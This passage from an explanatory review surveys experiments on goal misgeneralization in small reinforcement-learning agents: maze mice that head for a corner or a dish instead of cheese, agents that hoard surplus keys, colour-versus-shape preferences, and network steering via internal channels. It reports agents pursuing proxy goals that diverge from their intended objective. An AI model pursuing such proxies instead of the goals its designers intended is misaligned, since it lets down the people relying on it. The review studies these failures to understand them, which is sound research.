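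The adversary can't search every possible maze, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two existing methods that each keep a collection of 4,096 levels. In robust prioritized level replay (PLR), the program draws new levels from the usual mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on levels from the collection. The other method, ACCEL, adds copies of the training levels, altered by adding or removing walls or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments these edits never moved the cheese, so they could produce distinguishing levels only from existing ones.

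The program also has to estimate the best possible return in each maze. A practical estimate is the highest return the mouse has ever achieved there, which the researchers compared with an exact value computed from the shortest path to the cheese. But if the mouse has never reached the cheese in a maze, its highest return there is zero. The estimated regret is then also zero until the mouse happens to reach the cheese, even though the true regret may be large.

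Both methods, with either estimate, prevented corner-following at α = 0.01, where ordinary training failed. At lower values the results depended on the method:

| α | Ordinary training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Threshold for fetching the cheese | Fetches the cheese |
| 0.01 | Goes to the corner | Fetches the cheese with all four combinations |
| 0.001 to 0.00001 | Goes to the corner | Depends on the method; ACCEL with exact regret holds up throughout |
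| 0 | Goes to the corner | Goes to the corner, unless edits can move the cheese |

PLR with the practical estimate was the weakest combination. The share of distinguishing levels that the adversary found fell with α until it was too small to change the agent's behaviour. In a further experiment, ACCEL's edits could put the cheese anywhere, and it succeeded even at α = 0. This hardly counts as learning from corner mazes alone, since the editing program supplied the missing cases.

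All the agents trained for the same number of steps, although the regret-based runs took about 80 minutes instead of 40 because the program also had to play levels to score them. The difference in results therefore suggests that ordinary training failed mainly because of its mixture of levels. The same kind of network, with the same learning rule and reward, could learn to fetch the cheese once it trained on enough mazes where the cheese was not in the corner.

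Moving the cheese only a little helped less. In another version, the distinguishing generator placed the cheese within a small region around the corner, and the remaining levels had it exactly in the corner. Agents given ordinary training scored poorly on unrestricted mazes whatever the size of the region. Langosco and colleagues had seen steady improvement with larger regions, but they had placed the cheese within the region in every training maze.

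### A network that responded to both cheese and corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the 2022 agents, a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers.

They tested the network on about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square," the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It went to the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes and to the corner in others, even though it had never trained with cheese outside the corner region.

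Three distances helped predict which way the mouse would go: from the cheese to the corner, from the decision square to the cheese in steps, and from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line. A simple statistical model using all three was right 82.4 percent of the time. That is only 11 percentage points better than always guessing "cheese", so much of the behaviour remains unexplained, but the improvement suggests that the choice depended on the maze and wasn't random.

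Straight-line distance is the most revealing of the three. The mouse was more attracted to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same. A policy that weighed the delay before the reward would have ignored straight-line distance once it had taken the number of steps into account, because the reward depends on steps and the mouse can't walk through walls. The attraction seems to have been partly a response to nearby cheese in the picture, which is cruder than a plan to collect a reward.

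### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues then looked for the source of this attraction in the network's internal activity. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the picture. They identified 11 channels by eye in which high values appeared where the cheese was and moved with it.

To test whether the mouse's choices depended on these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' values with values recorded in a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly by carrying the cheese's position, though they seem to carry something else as well, since some moves changed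 even when the position was the same.

The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting one number in one channel to a high value, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. This is much stronger evidence than a map of which pixels matter, because it shows that changing the represented position changes where the mouse goes. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

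The steering worked best for targets near the route to the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in channel values from a maze with cheese near the corner, the mouse went to that spot, but it ignored values from a maze with cheese far from the corner. So the cheese's location affected how much it influenced the mouse, and the corner wasn't simply a fallback for mazes without attractive cheese.

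Alex Turner, a member of the same team, reported in a 2023 essay that the two influences can be adjusted separately. Turner recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese. When he subtracted the difference as the mouse moved around, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. He also recorded the difference in activity between a maze with an open path to the extreme top-right corner and one without. Adding that difference made the mouse head for the corner more strongly. Applying both changes at once produced both effects.

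Reversing either change did not produce the opposite effect. Adding the cheese difference didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it avoid the corner. Turner had no explanation for this. The demonstrations also consist mostly of individual mazes, without overall success rates. They are evidence that the network handles cheese and the corner at least partly separately, but they don't identify two complete goals inside it. In some mazes the unmodified mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner, which is hard to explain with exactly two goals.

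*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up, extended this work to an agent with several objects to collect. It attributes the choice of target mainly to activity that marks regions of the maze as of interest and changes as the agent collects objects. As in the earlier work, location strongly influenced which object the agent went for.

Turner also compared networks trained with corner regions of different sizes. The network whose cheese was always exactly in the corner never went out of its way for cheese. The one trained on a 2-by-2 region rarely did, and those trained on wider regions responded to the cheese. This fits the rewards they received, since only the network trained with cheese exactly in the corner could earn full reward without using the cheese's position.

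### Which came first in these networks

The 5-by-5 network is the clearest case here of an agent that learned both the cue and a limited form of the objective. This could have happened in at least three ways.

The mouse may have learned to head for the top-right corner before it learned to pick out the cheese there. Early in training, a mouse that wanders into the top-right region gets a reward far more often than one that stays elsewhere, and most of its useful moves are up or right.

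The network may instead have learned about nearby cheese first. In every maze, the last move before the reward is a step onto the cheese. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture, so it could have quickly learned to step onto adjacent cheese and taken longer to learn to cross the maze. The influence of straight-line distance on the finished network fits this history, but it also fits the others.

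Or the two may have developed together. Reaching the region more often gives the mouse more practice with cheese, and as it gets better at catching cheese, it gets more reward for reaching the region.

Within a level, the mouse reaches the corner region before it reaches the cheese. This order holds throughout training, so it doesn't show whether the network first learned to go to the corner or to the cheese. Langosco and colleagues published a training curve for the maze agent, but it shows only the return, which rises as either habit improves.

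We also don't know whether the agents that fetched the cheese at α = 0.1 had headed for the corner instead earlier in training. The regret-based runs could have provided a clue, because an adversary's collection should fill with distinguishing levels while the mouse ignores the cheese and lose them once the mouse starts fetching it. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the share of these levels averaged over all of training, which hides any rise and fall.

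Mini and colleagues' tests would work just as well on a network saved halfway through training. Running them on a series of checkpoints would show whether the cheese channels appeared before or after the mouse began to favour the corner.

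## Visual cues: the dish, the colour and the shape

In CoinRun and the corner mazes, an agent could follow the cue and ignore the rewarded object. Other cues can move with the reward, such as the object's own colour or a second object that is always on the same square. An agent following such a cue has to find it again in every level, so in training it looks just like an agent pursuing the objective.

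Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese in their maze with a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. After training, they tested the agent in mazes that had a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead of the yellow line. Apart from sometimes getting stuck in a corner, the agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102). This figure excludes cases where the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

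### Why neither choice is wrong

During training, the rewarded object was always a yellow line. A policy that goes to anything yellow earns exactly the same return on those levels as one that goes to any line, so further training on them would not favour either policy. The training reward also doesn't determine which choice is correct in the test mazes, because it is given for reaching a yellow line and those mazes contain a yellow gem and a red line instead. Which choice is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

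The game still rewards the agent for reaching the coin after it has been moved, but in the line-and-gem maze, calling colour the cue and shape the intended objective is only a convention. We can still ask which feature guided the agent first, but the reward doesn't determine which one should have come second.

### What the agent could see

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) set out to reproduce this result with the original code and found that the objects were often missing from the images the network received. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64, which leaves one square of a 25-by-25 maze two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time. When an object was still visible, it was a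 patch of one to four coloured pixels.

An agent with no preference could therefore favour the gem simply because it sees the gem more often. Suppose it goes to whichever object is visible, and picks each equally often when both or neither are. It would reach the gem in

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.65

of the levels, however much the two kinds of disappearance overlap. The observed 89 percent is well above that, so poor visibility probably explains only part of the result. It does make the result weaker evidence about colour and shape than it first appears, since in about half the levels the agent had no red line to reject.

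### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version. Every maze was 5 by 5 with no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. The original line and gem had been slightly different yellows. The new ones were pure colours, with each of the red, green and blue channels fully on or fully off. A training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes.

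In the first experiment, 100 agents each trained for 10 million steps to reach a yellow line. They differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then played the same 1,000 new levels. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one about 96, so episode length showed whether an agent was still competent. An agent heading for a yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible second object about 20 percent of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted reaching an object first in 80 percent of levels as a full preference for it.

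Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several competent agents had no preference. When the researchers changed the red line to green, many agents preferred the line to the gem, but others still chose the gem. If the agents had simply ranked colour above shape, they should have chosen the green line no more often than the red one.

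### Which colour channel the agent uses

The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line on a black background appears in both of those grids and is missing from the blue one. An agent can find it using either grid alone. What it does in the test then depends on which grid it learned to use:

| Agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
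|---|---|---|
| Red channel | Sees both; the line looks as it did in training | Sees only the gem |
| Green channel | Sees only the gem | Sees both; the line looks as it did in training |

An agent that uses the green channel will go to the yellow gem rather than the red line because it can't see the red line. The network may have nothing that corresponds to yellow, even though the agent's behaviour looks like a preference for yellow.

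The explanation also predicts that agents that choose a green line over a red one should choose the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with 100 new agents trained on plain black backgrounds. The agents split about evenly between the red and green lines, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in their preference between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). This relationship is fairly strong but weaker than the researchers expected, so the channel can't fully explain the agents' choices. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned the shape and also favoured green.

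The original game's textured backgrounds probably explain why the first 100 agents treated red and green lines so differently. The textures are not evenly spread across the three colour channels, so an object can stand out more in one channel than in another. The results for red and green lines were much more similar on black backgrounds.

A further experiment doesn't fit the earlier results. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the object. In the test they could choose between a yellow line, which looks identical in the red channel, and a red gem. They should have strongly preferred the line, but they split about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had no explanation. One untested explanation is that, because the green channel never showed the object in training, the weights reading it kept much of their random starting values.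 The yellow line's green component could then attract some agents and repel others.

### Rare seeds

To look for unusual agents, the researchers trained 512 on a white line, which appears in all three colour channels. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line but was still highly competent. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines were in single-channel colours, although it readily pursued purple lines. A third was competent with every pair and had no colour preference.

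Such agents would be easy to miss in a study with three or eight runs per setting. Every seed had the same reward and the same kind of levels, and the reward provided no incentive to switch channels. Small differences at the start may therefore have decided which channel an agent came to use, with nothing later to reverse the choice. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested only finished agents, which could have drifted from one channel to another during training.

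### Cheese on a dish

Abdel Sadek and colleagues based their mazes on the line-and-gem experiment but removed its main ambiguity. Each maze contains cheese and a dish, and only the cheese earns a reward. In ordinary levels the cheese lies on the dish at a random spot, while the distinguishing generator places the two independently. A level ends as soon as the mouse reaches either one, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish can no longer get the cheese.

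As in the corner mazes, the network receives a separate grid for each kind of thing, and the cheese and the dish are each shown as a single marked square on their own grid. With one grid each, they would be interchangeable in ordinary levels. The researchers wanted a clear case of cue-following, so they gave the network six identical copies of the dish grid and only one cheese grid.

A simplified network shows why copies matter. Suppose its pull towards a square is a weighted sum of the seven grids, with all the weights starting at zero. In an ordinary level all seven grids are the same, so training changes every weight by the same amount, u. The pull towards cheese alone grows by u, and the pull towards the dish alone by 6u. When the two objects come apart, the mouse goes to the dish. (Levels that penalize going to the dish also reduce its pull six times as fast, but such levels are rare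 when α is small.)

With ordinary training for 200 million steps, the agents reliably went for the cheese once α reached about 0.01. At lower values they went to the dish instead, though they still did well on ordinary levels. In the corner mazes, α had to reach about 0.1, so the agents were easier to train out of pursuing the dish than the corner, even though the researchers had deliberately strengthened the dish cue.

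One reason may be that the mice learn different skills in the ordinary levels. A mouse trained with cheese on a dish has to find a marked square in a new place every time, so to get the cheese in a distinguishing level it only has to respond to a different grid. A mouse trained with cheese in the corner can do well without learning to steer by a marked square, so it also has to learn that skill from the rare exceptions. The difficulty of giving up a cue would then depend on how much of its cue-following behaviour the agent can reuse.

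### Availability and predictivity

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also varied the number of dish grids. With only one, ordinary training was somewhat robust even at small values of α. Adding more made agents considerably more likely to follow the dish. Regret-based training was about equally robust regardless of the number of grids.

The extra grids contained no new information, since the dish accompanied the reward exactly as often as before and the reward for switching to the cheese was the same. But the number of grids affected which of several good enough policies training found. Their theorem doesn't determine which one that will be, so its result is the same for one grid as for six.

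Research on image classifiers describes this difference using the terms predictivity and availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines a feature's predictivity as the fraction of examples in which the feature gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. For a mouse trained at α = 0.001, the cheese is a slightly better predictor of reward than the dish, but six grids make the dish more available.

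*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separated a cue's predictivity from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. It used photographs of birds in which the background often matches the kind of bird. The classifiers relied on the background more than a statistically optimal classifier would have, so predictivity alone couldn't explain their choices. Changing the background's availability also changed how well they recognized birds on backgrounds that didn't match.

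Availability is hard to measure outside simple cases like the dish, where an experimenter can count grids. If the only evidence that a feature is available is that the network used it, availability can't explain why the network used it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure based on the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the network's output on others. A network learns patterns fastest when those patterns line up with the kernel's strongest directions, so the measure is how closely a feature lines up with those directions.

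If availability means speed of learning, a network should learn the more available of two equally predictive features first. This is a reason to expect an agent to learn to follow the dish before it learns to seek the cheese. But the theory behind the measure is about networks that learn from a fixed set of examples, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent's moves partly determine what it learns from next.

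### Does the mouse leave the dish later?

In another experiment with the dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training from 200 million to as many as 1,500 million steps. Every 100 million steps, they measured how much true reward the agents earned on 256 distinguishing levels, averaging over three runs. At α = 0.001, the agents were still following the dish at 200 million steps but gradually stopped after that.

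This is much better evidence about the order of learning than anything from the finished agents. It comes from the same training runs at different times, with the mixture of levels unchanged, and it fits the account in which agents learn the cue first and the objective later. The researchers didn't report a proxy score at the later checkpoints, but that matters less here than in the corner mazes. Reaching either object ends the level, so a mouse can't collect both when they are on different squares. A mouse that used to reach the dish and now reaches the cheese must have changed where it goes.

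The first measurement came at 100 million steps, so the evidence can't show whether the mouse went for the dish from the start or briefly went for the cheese first. The results are also averaged over three runs, so a gradual rise could mean either that each agent changed gradually or that the agents switched abruptly at different times.

At still lower values of α, further training brought diminishing returns, and even 1,500 million steps didn't make ordinary training as robust as most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million. It is tempting to conclude that these agents had settled on the dish for good. But they had also seen very few exceptions. If each game uses one maze per round of training, as assumed earlier for the corner mazes, the approximate numbers are:

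| α | Training steps | Distinguishing mazes seen | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 million | 15,600 | Goes for the cheese |
| 0.001 | 200 million | 1,560 | Still follows the dish |
| 0.001 | 1,500 million | 11,700 | Has gradually moved away from the dish |
| 0.0001 | 1,500 million | 1,170 | Much less improvement |

The agent at α = 0.0001 saw fewer exceptions in its entire long run than the agent at α = 0.001 saw before it began to change. With ten times more training, the agent at α = 0.0001 might have changed too. Or the ordinary levels between exceptions might have kept restoring the habit, in which case no amount of training would be enough. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

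The total number of exceptions isn't enough to predict the outcome across games, either. Corner-maze agents saw just as many exceptions at α = 0.01 and still went to the corner.

### Colour in one study, shape in another

The 2022 agents seemed to favour colour, but Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually had more influence. Although their study mainly concerns agents trained on one goal and then another, it began with 12 agents that each learned a single goal, which was a black, red or blue object in one of four shapes. These agents then had to choose between objects presented in pairs.

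The agents didn't always prefer shape to colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Brown and Young used a model fitted to the choices of all 298 agents in the study to estimate how strongly each feature carried over to new objects. The estimates were 8.9 for cross, 6.1 each for ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. The ranges for colours and shapes overlap, so whether agents prefer colour or shape probably depends on which colour and which shape.

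The studies also differed in several ways that could have changed how available each feature was:

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a maze square | 2–3 pixels | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Training goal | Yellow line | Mostly yellow or white lines | 12 coloured shapes |
| Training steps per goal | 200 million | 10 million | 3 million |
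| Agents per setting | Several | 100 or 512 | 1 |
| Usual result | Colour | Depends on the colour channel | Shape, with exceptions |

(The figure of 13 pixels assumes that the small mazes kept the original 64-by-64 picture.)

Low resolution may have weakened shape as a cue in the original 2022 experiment, where objects were only a few pixels in size and gave the network very little shape to learn from. A 16-pixel square, by contrast, leaves room for a recognizable cross. But low resolution can't explain why most agents in the 5-by-5 mazes chose the yellow gem over the red line, because their objects were almost as large as those in the 2026 study.

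The background may matter more. On black, a red line and a green line have no channel in common, so a network that finds lines in the green channel can't recognize a red one. In the 2026 mazes the walls are black, so the floor must be lighter. If it is white, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as the same dark cross in the green channel, and a network that learned the shape from one colour could recognize it in the other. This would make shape more available without changing the shapes.

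The choice of colours also favoured shape in the 2026 average. Black goals were the same colour as the walls, so colour was a poor way to find them, and the agents trained on them generalised by shape instead. In the 2022 test, by contrast, the gem shared both of the training line's active colour channels, while the red line shared only one.

Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to a known tendency of convolutional networks to classify objects by shape. This may partly explain their agents' behaviour, but it doesn't explain the difference between the studies, because the earlier agents used convolutional networks too. The networks differed in design, however, and the 2026 agents also received a penalty of 0.1 for every step that didn't reach the goal.

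Because only one agent was trained per sequence, the contrast between the red cross and the red diamond could also be partly due to the random seed. Changing the seed alone was enough to change preferences in the 2023 study. The broader pattern is more reliable because it draws on many combinations of colour and shape. A direct test would train one network with many seeds on the same objects, changing only the floor colour or the size of the squares, and compare the agents' choices at several checkpoints.

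## Keys and chests: pursuing the step before the reward

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent can't earn any reward until it picks up a key, and it later goes wrong by pursuing keys. The key helps bring about the reward, whereas a corner, a colour or a dish can accompany a reward without contributing to it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit the idea for the game to Matthew Barnett, who proposed it in 2019.

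Barnett's agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up a key by stepping on it. Stepping on a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Chests far outnumber keys in training, so an agent that goes from key to key will keep running into chests and opening them. Barnett hoped that the agent would learn to collect as many keys as possible, and that in a maze with many keys and few chests it would waste time on keys it couldn't use. Barnett compared this to the human appetite for calories, which served people well when food was scarce and persists now that it is plentiful.

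An agent that sees the whole maze could instead have learned to go to the nearest key, then to the nearest chest, and so on. It would have done well in both training and the test.

### Gathering keys it couldn't use

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment in an adapted version of Heist, one of the Procgen games. Their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is an early version of the 2022 paper that reported the CoinRun and maze results. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

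In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It also occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys already in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, leaving chests unopened.

The agent chased keys that were already in its inventory, which is the best evidence that the sight of a key attracted it directly. Chasing these keys served no purpose, because the agent could already use them to open chests. It probably had little practice with a full inventory, because with chests all around it would have used most keys soon after picking them up.

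The rest of the behaviour could also come from an agent that had learned "first the keys, then the chests", which would gather every key without treating keys as an end in themselves. Barnett had suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible, but Koch and colleagues didn't report such a comparison. They found a much lower return in the test than in training, but without a perfect agent's score in the same mazes, it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from collecting keys.

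### How a key earns credit

A key doesn't quite fit the definition of a cue, because picking one up helps to cause the reward. Only surplus keys, those the agent has no chest for, are useless. An agent that collected keys but never opened a chest would earn nothing in training, unlike a mouse that only goes to the corner. The intended and unintended behaviours therefore both include collecting keys and opening chests, but differ in how many keys the agent collects and when.

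Suppose the agent picks up a key and opens a chest 20 steps later. Under REINFORCE with γ = 0.999, the pickup gets 0.999²⁰, or 98 percent, of the credit that the final step gets. The keys-and-chests experiments used PPO with a critic, with settings that multiply credit by 0.999 × 0.95 = 0.949 for each step back from the reward. Before the critic has learned to predict anything useful, the pickup therefore gets only about 35 percent of the final step's credit.

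Once the critic has learned that an agent holding a key tends to get a reward, its reward prediction jumps when the agent picks up a key. The pickup therefore gets credit immediately.

Psychologists call a similar process in animals secondary reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes rewarding because it predicts a reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat a critic's predictions as the counterpart of such learned rewards. They note that a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the original reward keeps following it. By analogy, an agent that kept training in mazes full of keys should gradually stop collecting surplus keys, since they would bring no extra reward. Koch and colleagues' agent could not do this because it had stopped learning before the test.

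### What it costs to take every key

An invented example with two mice shows why training does so little to discourage the habit. A chest opened at step s adds γ^(s − 1) to the return, with γ set to 0.99 here. The direct mouse takes each key to a chest as soon as it can. The hoarder collects all the keys before going after any chests, opening only those it happens to step on along the way.

Suppose a level has 3 keys and 10 chests, with the keys 8 steps apart and chests along every route between them. The direct mouse chooses routes that reach a chest 3 steps after each key, while the hoarder runs into one 5 steps after each key. Once the keys are gone, both go to the nearest chest, 3 steps away. Now suppose a level has 10 keys and 3 chests, with no chests between the keys. The next key is always 3 steps away, and the next chest is always 8 steps away.

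| Level | Mouse | Opens chests at steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | Direct | 11, 19, 27 | 2.51 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | Hoarder | 13, 21, 27 | 2.47 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | Direct | 11, 22, 33 | 2.44 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | Hoarder | 38, 46, 54 | 1.91 |

Hoarding reduces the return by about 1 percent when keys are scarce and 22 percent when they are plentiful. In the level with scarce keys, the hoarder's only mistake is opening two chests slightly late. It has a use for all three keys, so it cannot learn from that level that a fourth would be worthless.

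Both published experiments used γ = 0.999, which reduces the two losses to about 0.1 and 2.4 percent. Delay alone therefore barely penalizes hoarding, even in mazes full of keys. An agent loses much more if it runs out of time or gets stuck, because it misses about a third of the reward for each chest it leaves unopened in the second level. If hoarding caused the large drop that Koch and colleagues saw, it was probably because agents left chests unopened.

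### Three keys and ten chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game in 2025 with the same numbers of keys and chests. Their ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and their distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. A level ends when the mouse has opened as many chests as the keys allow, or after 128 steps. The network receives the keys in the maze and the keys in the inventory on separate grids, so it is much less likely to confuse the two.

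The proxy goal is harder to define here than in the other mazes because it rewards both keys and chests, and there is no obvious way to weight them. Even a mouse pursuing the true goal should sometimes detour for a second key, if that saves enough time on later chests. So the researchers measured how many keys the mouse held on average. In a distinguishing level it can use only three, so a higher number suggests that it collects too many.

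The agents trained for 400 million steps, twice as long as in the other two games. With ordinary training, they collected more keys than they needed unless at least about 10 percent of levels came from the distinguishing generator, the same threshold as in the corner mazes. If each game again used one maze per round of training, an agent at α = 0.01 saw about 31,000 mazes with surplus keys and still didn't learn to leave the extra keys behind.

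This failure could instead reflect a gap in the mouse's abilities. Every ordinary level has ten chests, so one is usually close by, and the mouse may not have learned to cross the maze to reach one. It has to travel to find the three scattered keys, but it may be able to do so only when a key is the target. A high number of keys in the inventory fits either explanation, because a mouse that can't find the chests also holds its keys for a long time.

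Agents trained only on distinguishing levels had the opposite problem. They did well with 10 keys and 3 chests but worse with 3 keys and 10 chests, a mix they had never encountered. Even training with surplus keys in every level didn't produce a general ability to open chests.

### A regret estimate that missed the problem

Regret-based training did better than ordinary training in the corner mazes, but with keys and chests the result depended on how the program estimated regret. ACCEL, the level-editing method, did worse than ordinary training when it used the practical estimate, which relies on the mouse's highest past return in a level.

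Suppose a hoarding mouse opens one chest out of three every time it plays a distinguishing level. Its true regret is nearly 2, since it could have opened two more. But its highest past return is no better than its current one, so its estimated regret is 0. In an ordinary level with chests everywhere, the same mouse may open three chests on a lucky attempt and two on most others, for an estimated regret of nearly 1. The adversary then keeps the ordinary level and drops the distinguishing level, which would have exposed the hoarding.

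The problem is worse here than in the corner mazes, where a single lucky visit to the cheese shows that a reward is available. A high return with ten keys and three chests requires a series of good moves, which rarely happens by chance. With the practical estimate, the adversary failed to make distinguishing levels more common than they were in the original mixture. ACCEL's editing probably made things worse by filling its collection with variants of levels whose estimates were wrong. Robust PLR, which can't edit levels, was less affected by these errors.

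With exact regret, ACCEL was robust at every positive α tested. To calculate it, the program tried every sensible order of collection. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, there are 720 ways to choose three chests and put them in order, 6 orders for the keys, and 5 ways to interleave the two so that a key is always available for the next chest:

720 × 6 × 5 = 21,600.

The program found the shortest distances between all the objects, calculated the return for each sequence of objects, and chose the sequence with the highest return. This is feasible in a small maze with known rules, but few realistic tasks would allow it.

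Researchers are still looking for better estimates of regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) includes a test environment in which the agent needs a key to unlock a door, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. Because the agent has to face the door and choose a separate "use" action, it is less likely to succeed by accident than a mouse that opens chests by walking into them. But the environment has only one key, so it can't be used to test whether an agent would collect more keys than it needs.

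### Which comes first, the key or the chest?

Koch and colleagues suggest that their agent may have learned to pursue keys because it collects them more often than it opens chests, and agents learn more easily from frequent events. The agent can't open a chest without first picking up a key.

They cite Singh and colleagues for the general point about sparse rewards. That study put a simulated animal in a small grid with two boxes of food. The animal had to open a box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and judged each by how much the animal ate. The best one also rewarded opening boxes. Under some others, the animal kept both boxes open more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

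This behavior closely resembles collecting surplus keys, but Singh and colleagues' animal was rewarded for opening boxes, whereas the keys-and-chests agent was never rewarded for collecting a key. Singh and colleagues' experiment shows that rewarding an intermediate step can both help an agent learn and distract it, but not that an agent will come to pursue a step that earns nothing by itself.

Key pickups and chest openings also differ little in frequency in the training mazes. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, a competent agent picks up 3 keys and opens 3 chests. Pickups greatly outnumber openings only when keys are plentiful, as in the test.

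How reliably keys predict reward may explain the mouse's pursuit of them better than frequency does. In training, a mouse that wanders onto a key will probably get a reward soon, because there are chests all around. A mouse that wanders onto a chest gets nothing unless it has a key, and at least seven of the ten chests stay shut however well it plays. Keys therefore predict reward better than chests do, even though the reward comes from opening chests.

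Either account predicts that the mouse learns to seek keys first and opens chests by accident until it learns to seek them too. But credit fades with distance from the reward, so early in training the steps just before a chest opens get the most credit, and a mouse holding a key might learn to step onto nearby chests before it learns to look for keys. Whichever it learns first, the mouse should learn to leave surplus keys alone last, and only if the training mixture includes enough levels with surplus keys.

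The published learning curves can't settle this. Koch and colleagues plotted only the average return, which doesn't separate keys from chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted the keys held only at the end of training. It isn't known whether the agents that succeeded at α = 0.1 went through a stage of hoarding keys.

The missing evidence is a count, at each checkpoint, of the keys collected, chests opened and surplus keys taken in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. An untrained mouse also picks up surplus keys by accident, so the counts would need to be compared with those for a randomly moving mouse. A second test could place the mouse equally far from a key and a chest, once without a key and once holding one. If the mouse went for the key in both cases at early checkpoints, but took the held key to the chest at later ones, it would have learned to pursue keys before it learned to use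 them to open chests.

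## Training on one goal and then another

An experimenter can also train an agent on one goal, switch to another and test what remains of the first. This can show whether early learning lasts and whether it changes what the agent learns next. An early cue would matter much less if later training replaced it, as happened with Elliott and colleagues' mouse, which headed for the corner partway through training and for the cheese at the end. Because the experimenter chooses the order of the goals, this method can't show whether agents learn cues before objectives on their own.

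### Twelve goals and 276 choices

Brown and Young started with their 12 single-goal agents, each trained to reach a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring for 3 million steps of PPO in 8-by-8 mazes. They then trained copies of these agents for another 3 million steps on a new goal, which was always red or black because blue would have duplicated red, since each fills one colour channel. The first analysis used the 12 one-stage agents and the resulting 96 two-stage agents, 108 in all. Other agents trained with a distractor in the maze, an object that had no effect on the reward, and brought the total to 298.

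In the test, every maze contained two objects from a set of 24, which included a new colour and two new shapes. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training gave the agents no reason to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young checked whether one score per object could account for them. If it can, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

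P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose an agent chooses A over B 73 percent of the time, and B over C equally often. The scores of A and B then differ by 1 point, as do those of B and C. A therefore scores 2 points higher than C, and the agent should choose A over C 88 percent of the time. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The researchers fitted scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used those scores to predict the rest. The predictions matched the agent's preference in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore largely coherent, although an agent could behave this way without anything like a ranking of objects inside its network.

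To measure how strongly a single feature attracted an agent, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with that feature. They call the result the agent's value for the feature. (This is separate from the return that a critic predicts.)

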